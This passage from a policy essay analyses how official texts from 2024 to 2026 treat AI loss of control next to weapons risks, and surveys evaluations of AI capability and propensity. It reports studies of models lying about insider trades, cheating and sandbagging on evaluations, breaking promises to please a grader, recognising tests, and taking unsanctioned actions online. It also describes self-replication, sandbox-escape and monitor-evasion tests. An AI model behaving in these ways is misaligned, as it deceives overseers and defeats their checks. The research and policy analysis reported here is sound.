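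Later studies tested written protocols and laboratory work separately. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that novices with a model had almost five times the odds of writing a workable protocol for a difficult virology task, compared with novices who had only the internet. In summer 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone on a series of harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for a dangerous workflow. They reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). About 5 percent of the model group completed the core tasks, against nearly 7 percent of the internet group, a difference well within chance. The model group did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 69 percent succeeded against 55 percent, a difference that just missed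 statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models raised the chance of success by a factor of 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.7 to 2.6.

The results are consistent with Vogel's account. Models help a good deal with what people can write down, and much less clearly with what they have to do by hand. The trial is limited as a guide to policy because its participants used models from mid-2025, the results came out in February 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. Tests that take months to run and report will usually cover models that people have stopped using.

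Questions with known answers exist, and they measure knowledge well. After three years of uplift studies, it is still uncertain how much that knowledge helps someone build a weapon.

### Thresholds made of adjectives

Turning a test score into a decision is the weakest part of the case for focusing on weapons. Company thresholds rely on words such as "meaningful" and "significantly", and they use different baselines. As quoted by METR, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools people had in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Microsoft grades a model "high" if it gives meaningful uplift to an expert making a new threat or to someone with moderate training making a known one. Two careful testers could apply that standard to the same trial and give different grades.

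*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. The researchers scored what companies had written down, so a firm with good unpublished practices would look worse than it is. They also judged measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" and found that companies mostly described open research instead of safeguards.

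Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 show how a threshold works in practice. No single score settled whether the model had crossed it. The tests gave Anthropic reason to doubt that the model was too weak to help novices. That evidence was less conclusive than the idea of a threshold suggests, but Anthropic could act on it because its policy already tied the threshold to a set of safeguards.

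### Escape and self-copying

The capabilities behind loss of control are about as testable as those behind cyberattack. For example, testers can check whether a program has copied itself to another machine.

At Bletchley, UK AISI and METR demonstrated an early version of such a test. They told an agent to steal a student volunteer's login details and gave it no further instructions. According to UK AISI, the agent made a plan, researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but failed to set up an account to send it from. The test is crude, but it breaks a vague danger into steps, so evaluators can see which one stopped the agent.

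RepliBench, which UK AISI published in spring 2025, thoroughly tests whether models can copy themselves. It divides replication into stages, such as obtaining a model's weights, renting computers, earning money and surviving on a new machine, and covers them with 20 families of tasks. In 15 of the 20 families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the original study, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. In March 2026 the institute added SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of the sealed environments in which testers run them.

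These tests have the same limits as the biological ones. A model that passes each stage separately may still fail to complete the whole sequence when real banks and cloud companies check identities. But a government that accepts multiple-choice tests as evidence about bioweapons has no technical reason to reject this kind of evidence about replication.

### Measuring what a model tends to do

A test of propensity has to give the model an opportunity to do harm without instructing it to. To learn how often an agent breaks into servers while writing market reports, a tester must ask for a market report, put a login page in the agent's way, and see whether it breaks in.

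Apollo Research built a test of this kind for the Bletchley summit. A language model ran a simulated stock portfolio and had been told that insider trading was illegal. It was then warned that the company was failing and given a tip about a coming merger. It traded on the tip 70 percent of the time, and often lied when its manager asked about it. UK AISI cautioned that one example in a toy environment doesn't show how likely such behavior is in real use. Still, the test gave officials a measured rate on the day they first discussed the subject.

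UK AISI has since made such tests routine. It has published tests of whether models would sabotage safety research and an investigation of three Claude models for misalignment. In September 2026 it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people's systems depend on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI concluded from its own evaluations that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

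Both findings can be true, because a model may break fewer rules on average and still break one particular rule more often. But officials won't find a single figure for how Astra tends to behave, because the result depends on which situations the testers thought to build. Biology tests also depend on the testers' choices, but the steps needed to make a weapon limit which tasks they can choose. Nobody has a comparable list of the situations in which an agent might misbehave.

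Testers measuring a model's skill sometimes learn about its propensities by accident. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents taking unapproved actions on the live internet during cyber evaluations in July 2026. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the institute's count of 19 instances across 122 attempts. The institute remained uncertain how far the model understood that its targets were real people.

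### Models that recognize the test

That uncertainty matters because a model may behave differently when it thinks someone is testing it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell test prompts from prompts from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and human judges 0.92. Newer models can also infer details about who is running them. In April 2026, UK AISI placed an agent in a sealed environment with countermeasures against snooping. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

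Recognizing a test is harmless if the model behaves the same way regardless. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI investigated whether it does in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They studied reward-seeking, a model's habit of doing whatever it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its output in training or testing. In ordinary tests, a reward-seeker and a well-behaved model look identical because the grader usually rewards good behavior.

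To test whether a model follows its developers' wishes or the grader, the researchers changed what it believed about each. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents that stated the reverse. Then they gave both copies the same coding job, in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but cannot finish without it. The first copy should keep the promise if it follows its developers' wishes and break it if it follows the grader.

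They applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training, and ran about 300 trials per condition. The late snapshot broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an early snapshot were 40 percent and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training.

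Several checks make this more convincing. The team's summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a similar result on a second honesty test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify reports to regulators. In coding-style tests that set other authorities against each other, such as users against a fictional EU regulation, the gap changed comparatively little. A model that others had deliberately trained to cheat had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

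OpenAI never released these snapshots, and safety training might have changed the result. The upward trend was also stronger on some tests than on others. The invented documents seem to have made honesty more salient in general, since both copies of the early snapshot broke fewer promises than the untreated model.

The finding is still troubling for official testers, because a model like the late snapshot would pass an honesty test as long as it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Testers would learn little from its score about what it would do when nobody was grading. Højmark and colleagues also show models treating a conflict between grader and user as a trap and choosing the user for that reason. The transcripts are hand-picked, so they don't establish how often this happens.

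Yet the study does measure propensity, with a control condition and a numerical result, and it does not depend on the model being candid. A tester must be able to retrain the model, however, and needs snapshots from the training run to see a trend. Companies can do this whenever they like, but a government institute with voluntary agreements can do it only if the company lets it.

### How large the gap is now

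Models could also hide their true abilities in weapons tests. A model could fail a biology exam on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or inflate its score by cheating. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Even a weapons score therefore depends on an assumption about the model's propensity to try and not to cheat.

Testers have better remedies for models that hide their capabilities than for models that hide their propensities. In December 2025 the British institute published a contest in which one team built sandbagging models and another tried to catch them with ten methods. Watching the models' outputs did not work reliably. Training the models briefly on a correct answer restored their full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, causing false alarms. This method requires a correct answer to train on, and it has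 no equivalent for propensity, because training a model to behave well changes the propensity being tested.

As of December 2026, testers can score the capabilities behind loss of control about as well as they score cyberattack, and faster than they can settle a biology question that needs a laboratory. Propensity is still harder to test, mainly because good behavior is hard to interpret. An agent that attacks strangers' software in a test has shown that it will sometimes do so, but one that behaves well through a thousand tests may be safe or may have noticed that it was being tested. OpenAI warns in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability". A poor score on a biology exam, after a serious effort to draw out the model's best work, is much stronger evidence that the model cannot help than good behavior is that an agent is safe.

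Such a gap gives officials a reason to word a duty on loss of control differently, for example by requiring companies to report failures instead of certifying that there are none, but it is a poor reason to leave the danger off a list. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share their research, so both could use much the same methods. Britain kept autonomous systems among its published priorities. The United States assigned the subject of autonomy to its institute in one memorandum but did not include it among the domains of the taskforce that followed.

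## 2024 to 2026: the official texts that do name loss of control

US federal agencies gave autonomy an uncertain place in their testing plans, but other official texts from the same years explicitly named loss of control. Ministers at a summit in Seoul, EU drafters, a Chinese standards committee, and legislators in California and New York all listed it or something close to it, often alongside weapons. Any explanation of why the US federal government did so little about the danger should also account for why these other bodies did more.

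### The Seoul statement

On May 22, 2024, ministers from 27 countries, including the United States, and a representative of the EU agreed on the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognized that a frontier model could pose "severe risks" by helping non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or by having the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Their examples of evasion were getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, and replicating or adapting without explicit human approval.

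These severe risks do not include cyberattacks, nuclear weapons or radiological weapons. If officials had taken their list straight from existing agencies, they would probably have included at least one of them. Older institutions still influenced the drafting. In the paragraph on weapons, the ministers could cite two disarmament treaties and a Security Council resolution. They had no treaty to cite on evading oversight, so they noted the importance of gathering more data.

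The statement does not define loss of control or impose a duty on anyone. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That summit produced no agreed thresholds.

Some summaries again made weapons more prominent. The headline points of the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* give biological and chemical weapons as the example of a severe risk, and evasion of oversight appears only in the text below them. But *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), from the regulatory news service MLex, used evasion of oversight as its example. MLex also reported that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement.

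### Two editions of the Safety Report

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which had full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The 2025 edition defines loss of control much as the 2026 glossary does and calls such scenarios hypothetical. Its authors broadly agreed that existing systems could not cause loss of control, but disagreed about the next several years: some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability that deserved attention because the harm would be so great. The 2026 edition says that current systems still lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.

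As Uuk and colleagues recount, the 2025 report still included passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions to AI out of trust or competitive pressure. The 2026 chapter narrowed the category by dropping this type.

Both editions survey evidence and are not binding. The United States backed the first but not the second. Their practical influence comes through people who draft other documents, some of whom also worked on the reports.

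### How the EU list changed

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Its articles do not list those risks, but recital 110, in the preamble, gives examples, including "unintended issues of control", a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration. Several other examples, such as models that copy themselves or control physical systems, match items on the list of tests that companies accepted at the White House in July 2023. These items therefore remained in an official text after President Trump rescinded the American order that had included some of them.

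A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty. The European Commission appointed outside experts to write a code that would give companies something more definite to follow. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, did this for systemic risk. There were three chairs:

- Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the group on assessing risk.
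- Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce it.
- Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on company governance.

The six vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung and Daniel Privitera. Anderljung was lead author on "Frontier AI Regulation", the 2023 paper whose wording on human control reappeared in Biden's executive order. Privitera helped lead the writing of the Safety Report.

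The first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from November 2024, already listed loss of control as a systemic risk. The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), a feedback form for participants, shows that the draft had a section titled "Taxonomy of systemic risks". The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin wrote that the drafters then "seesawed" on what counted as a systemic risk.

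| Danger | First draft, November 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Listed | Companies must assess it |
| Cyber offense | Listed | Companies must assess it |
| Loss of control | Listed | Companies must assess it |
| Manipulation | Listed | Companies must assess it |
| Automated AI research | Listed separately | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | An example to consider |

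The third draft, in March 2025, separated risks that companies had to assess from others that they could consider, and put discrimination in the optional group. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this made protection of fundamental rights voluntary. The final text partly addresses their objection by requiring companies to draw on a list of further examples, including discrimination, threats to democratic processes and concentration of power, when they look for other systemic risks. But companies need to assess any of these fully only if they conclude that their model poses it.

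The inherited-agencies explanation does not fit this case well. The EU had discrimination laws and national equality bodies to enforce them, and nothing comparable for loss of control, yet discrimination became an optional risk category while loss of control is mandatory. The Act's definition of systemic risk is a better explanation, because it covers only dangers specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker models can also discriminate.

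The drafters also cut the number of commitments for makers of models with systemic risk, from 16 in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to ten in the final version of the chapter. The Commission's July 2025 press release, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, listed chemical and biological weapons and loss of control as examples of systemic risk but did not mention cyberattack.

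### What a company must do under the Code

The final text of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, briefly defines loss of control. It then lists possible causes, including a model's misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in its goals, and autonomous creation or improvement of AI systems.

A company cannot skip the subject because its model seems harmless. As CSET, the Georgetown research center, explains, providers must always assess all four specified risks. For loss of control, this involves six main steps:

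1. **Scenarios.** The company describes how people might lose control of this particular model.
2. **Tests.** It evaluates what the model can do and tends to do, including some open-ended testing for unexpected behavior. Its methods must minimize the chance that the model deceives the testers.
3. **Estimate.** It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. A verbal rating such as "moderate" is enough.
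4. **Tiers.** It sets measurable levels of risk, at least one of which the model has not reached.
5. **Decision.** It proceeds only if it finds the risk acceptable with a safety margin. Otherwise it must add safeguards and, where necessary, restrict, delay or withdraw the model.
6. **Reports.** It sends its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office before release, then monitors the model and reports serious incidents. If a model copies its own weights out of secure storage, the company has five days to make an initial report.

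The Code also lists tendencies that could cause a systemic risk. One is "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for duties that the law would place on a person in the same position. The AI agent that broke into a server while writing a market report would show this tendency, and a company that saw the tendency in testing would have to take it into account.

Step 4 is relevant to the argument that officials list the risks that testers can measure. Companies must base the tiers on capabilities and may also consider propensities. A company can therefore define its tiers for loss of control by how well a model copies itself or evades monitoring, which testers can score fairly well, without determining how often it would do either unprompted. Companies may use other criteria for risks outside the specified four if tiers don't suit the risk, but they must use tiers for loss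 of control. The drafters thus required measurable tiers for a danger whose tests were still immature.

Those tests remain weak evidence. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of properties that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and rated the danger "weakly plausible," meaning that supporting evidence exists but comes mostly from artificial settings. They do not give a probability. The two studies of autonomous replication they reviewed gave conflicting results. Their review covers models released up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the more capable agents of 2026.

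Uuk and colleagues warn that loss of control may look less well supported by evidence than equally serious dangers with simpler causes, and they want regulators to adjust the evidence they expect accordingly. Samwald and colleagues had allowed for this in the Code by invoking the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. The American institute has nearly the opposite policy of concentrating on "demonstrable" risks.

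The Code's main weakness is its limited legal force. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) that following the Code does not create a legal presumption that a company has complied with the Act. They add that the EU has since removed the Commission's power to extend a code to companies that have not signed. Meta still has to assess systemic risks because the Act is binding, but it can argue about what that involves.

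The chairs had assumed that only five to 15 companies would face these duties. In a statement published with the final text, they asked for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and complained that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier developments. The office has since paid outsiders to help with testing, including METR for loss of control, so loss of control has reached all four degrees of recognition in the EU.

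### China's framework

In September 2024, TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, published China's AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Chin, its two main classes are risks inherent in the technology, which come from models, data and systems, and risks in using it, which may be cyber, real-world, cognitive or ethical.

The committee listed weapons among the real-world risks, warning that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The wording is close to that of Biden's executive order. Loss of control comes last among the ethical risks, where the committee described a future in which AI systems obtain outside resources, copy themselves, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. The framework describes this as a distant prospect and has few measures aimed at it.

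The committee gave the subject more weight in version 2.0, published in September 2025. It added preventing loss of control to the framework's basic principles, called for AI to remain under human control at all times, and described uncontrolled AI as a possible threat to human survival. It also recommended ways to interrupt a system in an emergency.

Version 2.0 also uses the Chinese term for loss of control in another sense. One entry lists the risk of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, meaning that extremists might obtain that knowledge from a model. This is a misuse risk, so counting the phrase in Chinese texts will overestimate how often officials mean a system that escapes human control.

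Both versions list loss of control as a risk category and recommend responses. As guidance, they aren't legally binding on companies. However, Chinese standards committees often turn such guidance into detailed technical standards, so the 2025 change may matter more than its legal status suggests.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, because a model does one of three things:

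- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Two of the three entries concern a model acting without effective human direction. Cyberattack, which federal agencies treat mainly as misuse, is included only when no human is meaningfully supervising the model.

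Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks, including the risk of models used inside the company getting around oversight. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

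The statute counts loss of control, which it does not define, as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The agent that broke into a server would not qualify, since nobody was hurt. But developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their monitoring, even if nobody is injured, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This requirement closes the gap that Biden's order had left in the reporting of deception.

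New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Under the bill the legislature passed that June, a reportable safety incident could include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. That wording closely fits the unordered break-in, although one stolen database might not show enough added risk. Amendments agreed with the governor largely replaced the bill's definitions with California's but kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 only California's duties are in force.

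### South Korea's institute

South Korea's science ministry opened an AI Safety Institute inside a government electronics laboratory in November 2024. The ministry said the institute would address risks from technical limitations, human misuse and loss of control. This list puts loss of control on the same level as misuse, as the British government's 2023 discussion paper did.

Korea's AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large models to manage risk, but Schwab and colleagues found that it names neither loss of control nor CBRN weapons. They also found that Korea's institute, whose mission includes loss of control, has no enforcement power. California's law does name loss of control, but the state has no institute to run tests.

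### Twenty middle powers

Schwab and colleagues show how common such texts are outside the two countries that build most frontier models. They studied twenty "middle powers" (counting the EU as one), which have no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched each one's laws, official guidance and strategies. They found 101 relevant documents and coded each provision by who must do what and with what legal force. Anthropic's Claude helped find and code many of the provisions, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

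The researchers included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or contained rules aimed at risks specific to it. They treated loss of control and CBRN uplift as "brightlines" for the second test. A rule on either met that test, even in a document about AI in general, because they judged that narrow systems do not pose these risks.

Among provisions on assessing risk, 11 name loss of control and 11 name CBRN uplift. Cyber risks and fundamental rights each appear in 21, and concentration of power appears in five. These are counts of provisions, so one document can be counted several times. Five of the 11 provisions on loss of control concern assessment before a model's release, and all five are in EU texts. Another four assign the assessment to public authorities.

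Elsewhere in the sample, loss of control appears more often than weapons. Of 127 prohibitions, one concerns CBRN and none concerns offensive cyber capability, while several concern loss of control, most of them in documents from the United Arab Emirates. Four provisions call for testing whether people can stop or override a system, and only two call for uplift tests. We would expect more provisions on weapons than on loss of control if officials always chose the dangers with the most developed tests.

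These numbers are too small to support strong conclusions. The researchers also excluded defense and national security documents, where governments are most likely to put rules about weapons. They chose the brightlines themselves, and one of them is from The Future Society, which helps lead a campaign for international bans covering both dangers. Still, the counts show that official interest in loss of control extends beyond Brussels.

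Governments have not agreed on what to do about loss of control. Emirati ethics documents forbid AI systems from autonomously hurting or deceiving people. New South Wales, in Australia, asks about emergency switches and limits on self-replication. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU Code tells companies not to proceed while the risk is unacceptable. Schwab and colleagues found no threshold or trigger common to any two of these.

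### Who wrote the texts and who got the work

One explanation for the contrast with Washington is that academics and civil regulators wrote these texts, while defense and intelligence agencies influenced American federal mandates. The EU Code fits this explanation well, and so do the Safety Reports, partly because the same people worked on both. Bengio, Schaake and Privitera all contributed to the 2026 report, as did Rishi Bommasani, lead author of a 2025 study for California's governor. Stix and colleagues note that this study mentioned loss of control before SB 53 did. The European and Californian texts are therefore not fully independent evidence that governments were reaching the same conclusion.

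The Chinese framework fits poorly because TC260, which made preventing loss of control a basic principle, is a security committee. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices the country's networks and online content, though researchers and companies also take part in the committee's work.

California fits this pattern only in part. Academics wrote the 2025 study, but elected legislators wrote the statute, the year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill. The statute is also evidence against a strong version of the political legibility explanation, because politicians who answer to voters passed and signed a law on loss of control.

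American federal texts don't divide neatly by author either. Biden's national security memorandum named autonomy even though it covered work by the NSA and the weapons laboratories. In Congress, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines loss of control very broadly. Its definition, quoted by Stix and colleagues, includes any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", so it would probably cover the break-in that nobody ordered.

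Who has to do the work better predicts whether a text creates a duty to address a danger. Under the EU Code and the two state laws, the company that built the model must assess the danger or report it. The drafters needed only an office that could receive reports, not an agency that already understood loss of control, and California used its emergency services. Biden's 2023 order follows the same pattern. It gave no agency a task on evasion of control, but it required companies to report test results on self-replication. The later federal mandates mostly assign work to agencies, so each danger needs an office that can take it on. Britain and South Korea met this need by creating institutes whose missions included loss of control from the start.

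This supports a narrower form of the inherited-agencies explanation, in which existing agencies limit a list mainly when the list also divides up their work. The evidence comes from only a few cases, and Korea's Framework Act is an exception because it puts duties on developers without naming loss of control.

| Text | How it describes loss of control | Duty | Highest degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul statement, 2024 | Capability or propensity to evade human oversight | None; ministers planned thresholds | Category |
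| Safety Reports, 2025 and 2026 | No clear path to regaining control | None | Category |
| EU Code, 2025 | Humans cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Signatories assess, reduce and report the risk | Funded test, through the AI Office |
| Chinese framework, 2024 and 2025 | AI gains resources and power and seizes control from humans | None; recommended measures | Category |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Evading the control of developer or user; "loss of control" undefined | Large developers publish plans; developers report incidents | Duty |
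| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Largely as in California | Similar, with 72-hour reports, from January 2027 | Duty |
| South Korean institute, 2024 | Named in its mission, beside misuse | None on companies | Category, with staff to study it |

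## 2025: Britain and the United States replace safety with security

While EU drafters were making loss of control a risk that companies had to assess, the two governments that had founded the first AI safety institutes removed the word "safety" from the institutes' names, Britain in February 2025 and the United States in June. A senior politician in each country publicly explained the change, so the announcements are a good test of the political legibility explanation, that officials favor dangers that voters and legislators recognize at once, can blame on somebody and will pay to counter.

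### Vance in Paris

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He committed to keeping American AI the world standard, avoiding regulation that could kill the industry, keeping AI free of ideological bias, and protecting workers (*JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He said the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Adamson and Madhani (2025) of the Associated Press called the speech a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. But Vance also said that not all safety concerns would "go out the window" (Hodges, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025).

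Vance focused on foreign dangers. He said some authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to block them.

He also argued that when a large established firm asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would help the public or the firm. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the market leaders, had warned about both loss of control and biological weapons, so suspicion of their motives doesn't explain why American officials would keep one danger and leave out the other.

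Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. A British spokesperson said one reason was that the declaration dealt weakly with national security.

### The British announcement

Three days later, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks the institute would address, but did not mention loss of control. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and work with the defense ministry's science laboratory.

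Kyle did mention loss of control in Munich. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* lists weapons, then cyberattack, and then "how AI could undermine human control", and Kyle later warned that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". Ten days afterward, he wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025). He again started with weapons, cyberattack and crime, but near the end he cited the Safety Report's warning that risks might come from "the models themselves". The press release left out loss of control, so people who saw only that would have thought the government had dropped the subject.

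The government presented the new name as a clarification. In a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said the name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that other programs in his department dealt with bias. This was only partly true, since the institute's founding paper had listed societal impacts among its four priorities for testing. One critic quoted by UKAuthority complained that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope after promising that the institute would tackle such harms. AI Now, a research institute that often criticizes the industry, objected to the partnership with the defense laboratory, arguing that security flaws in frontier models make them a threat in military use.

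### What the British institute went on studying

UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published on May 6, 2025, according to the trade association techUK (2025), sets out six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Two of these are hard to find in the press release, and a third, autonomous systems, covers much of what other texts call loss of control.

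The agenda was more ambitious on that subject than the institute's plans a year earlier. In February 2024 the testers had dropped the word "tendencies" from their description of the work. Now they proposed to study how prone models are to "severely misaligned actions", such as trying to escape human control permanently. To map how this might happen, they borrowed two methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power: the control-loop analysis that Barrett and colleagues had applied to AI, and fault tree analysis, which starts from a failure and works backward to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

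They use these maps to identify the capabilities a model would need, then build tests for each one with simulated websites and networks. In one test, the model must do a legitimate job while also smuggling out another model's weights without a monitoring system detecting it. The testers also planned to test whether a model could plant security flaws in an AI company's code that human reviewers would miss.

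The name somewhat influenced the agenda's wording. Its short definition of autonomous systems puts the misuse of AI "escalating out of control" before systems that do harm without meaningful human oversight. But the institute was more direct when recruiting. UK AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* described the institute's technical work as covering "misuse and loss of control", with one team for the first problem and two for the second.

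The control team assumes that a model may be trying to subvert its overseers and designs restrictions and monitoring that should work anyway. A red team tests these measures by playing the part of the misaligned model. The alignment team works on building systems that do not try to subvert anyone, because the institute expects control measures to become unreliable once models are capable enough. In a post that UK AISI published with the agenda, the alignment team warned that no known technical measures are reliable beyond artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

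UK AISI reported that success rates on its self-replication evaluations rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, though it had no evidence yet of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. In May 2026 it published a report on whether AI systems would become harder to oversee.

The British government changed the dangers it advertised much more than the dangers it studied. Kyle had promised in the press release that the institute's work would not change, and the main change in its work on loss of control was that it did more. If political legibility played a role, it affected the press release but had little effect on the scientists' later work.

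### The American announcement

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center would lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he promised that AI systems would remain secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, found this somewhat contradictory.

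| | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers in the press release | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, fraud, child sexual abuse | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons |
| Dropped or left out | Bias and freedom of speech | Autonomy; labels for AI-generated content |
| Added | A criminal misuse team; a partnership with the defense laboratory | Foreign influence and backdoors in adversaries' AI; tracking of foreign AI and its adoption; opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation |
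| Loss of control | Only in the minister's speech, letter and statement | No mention |

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had made labels for AI-generated content a focus, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. The omission of autonomy is more surprising, because Biden's memorandum of October 2024 was still in force and had told the institute to check whether models could carry out malicious behavior autonomously.

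The department did not define "demonstrable". The word makes more sense as a promise to avoid risks that critics call speculative, which was how NTIA had described evasion of human control a year earlier, than as a standard of evidence. Neither literal reading produces the department's list. If testers only need to demonstrate a capability, self-replication qualifies, since the British institute had published its RepliBench tests that spring. If the harm must already have happened, cyberattack qualifies but chemical attack does not, because there was no public case of one carried out with a model's help. Stix and colleagues later worried that the lack of a clear definition would encourage people to dismiss loss of control as speculative.

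One of the additions comes close to addressing loss of control. The center was to search adversaries' AI systems for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and for "other covert, malicious behavior". An American model that deceived its own developers might behave in much the same way, and testers could use some of the same methods to catch it. But the department asked for the search only in foreign adversaries' systems. This fits the political legibility explanation well, because officials can blame a foreign adversary for a hidden fault in a Chinese model. That September, the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that included how often they repeated Chinese government narratives.

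### Control in the AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces much of the text with comments by the think tank's staff. The plan's section on the national security risks of frontier models covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, and explosives, which are not part of the usual CBRN group. It gives CAISI the lead in testing, together with agencies with "relevant expertise."

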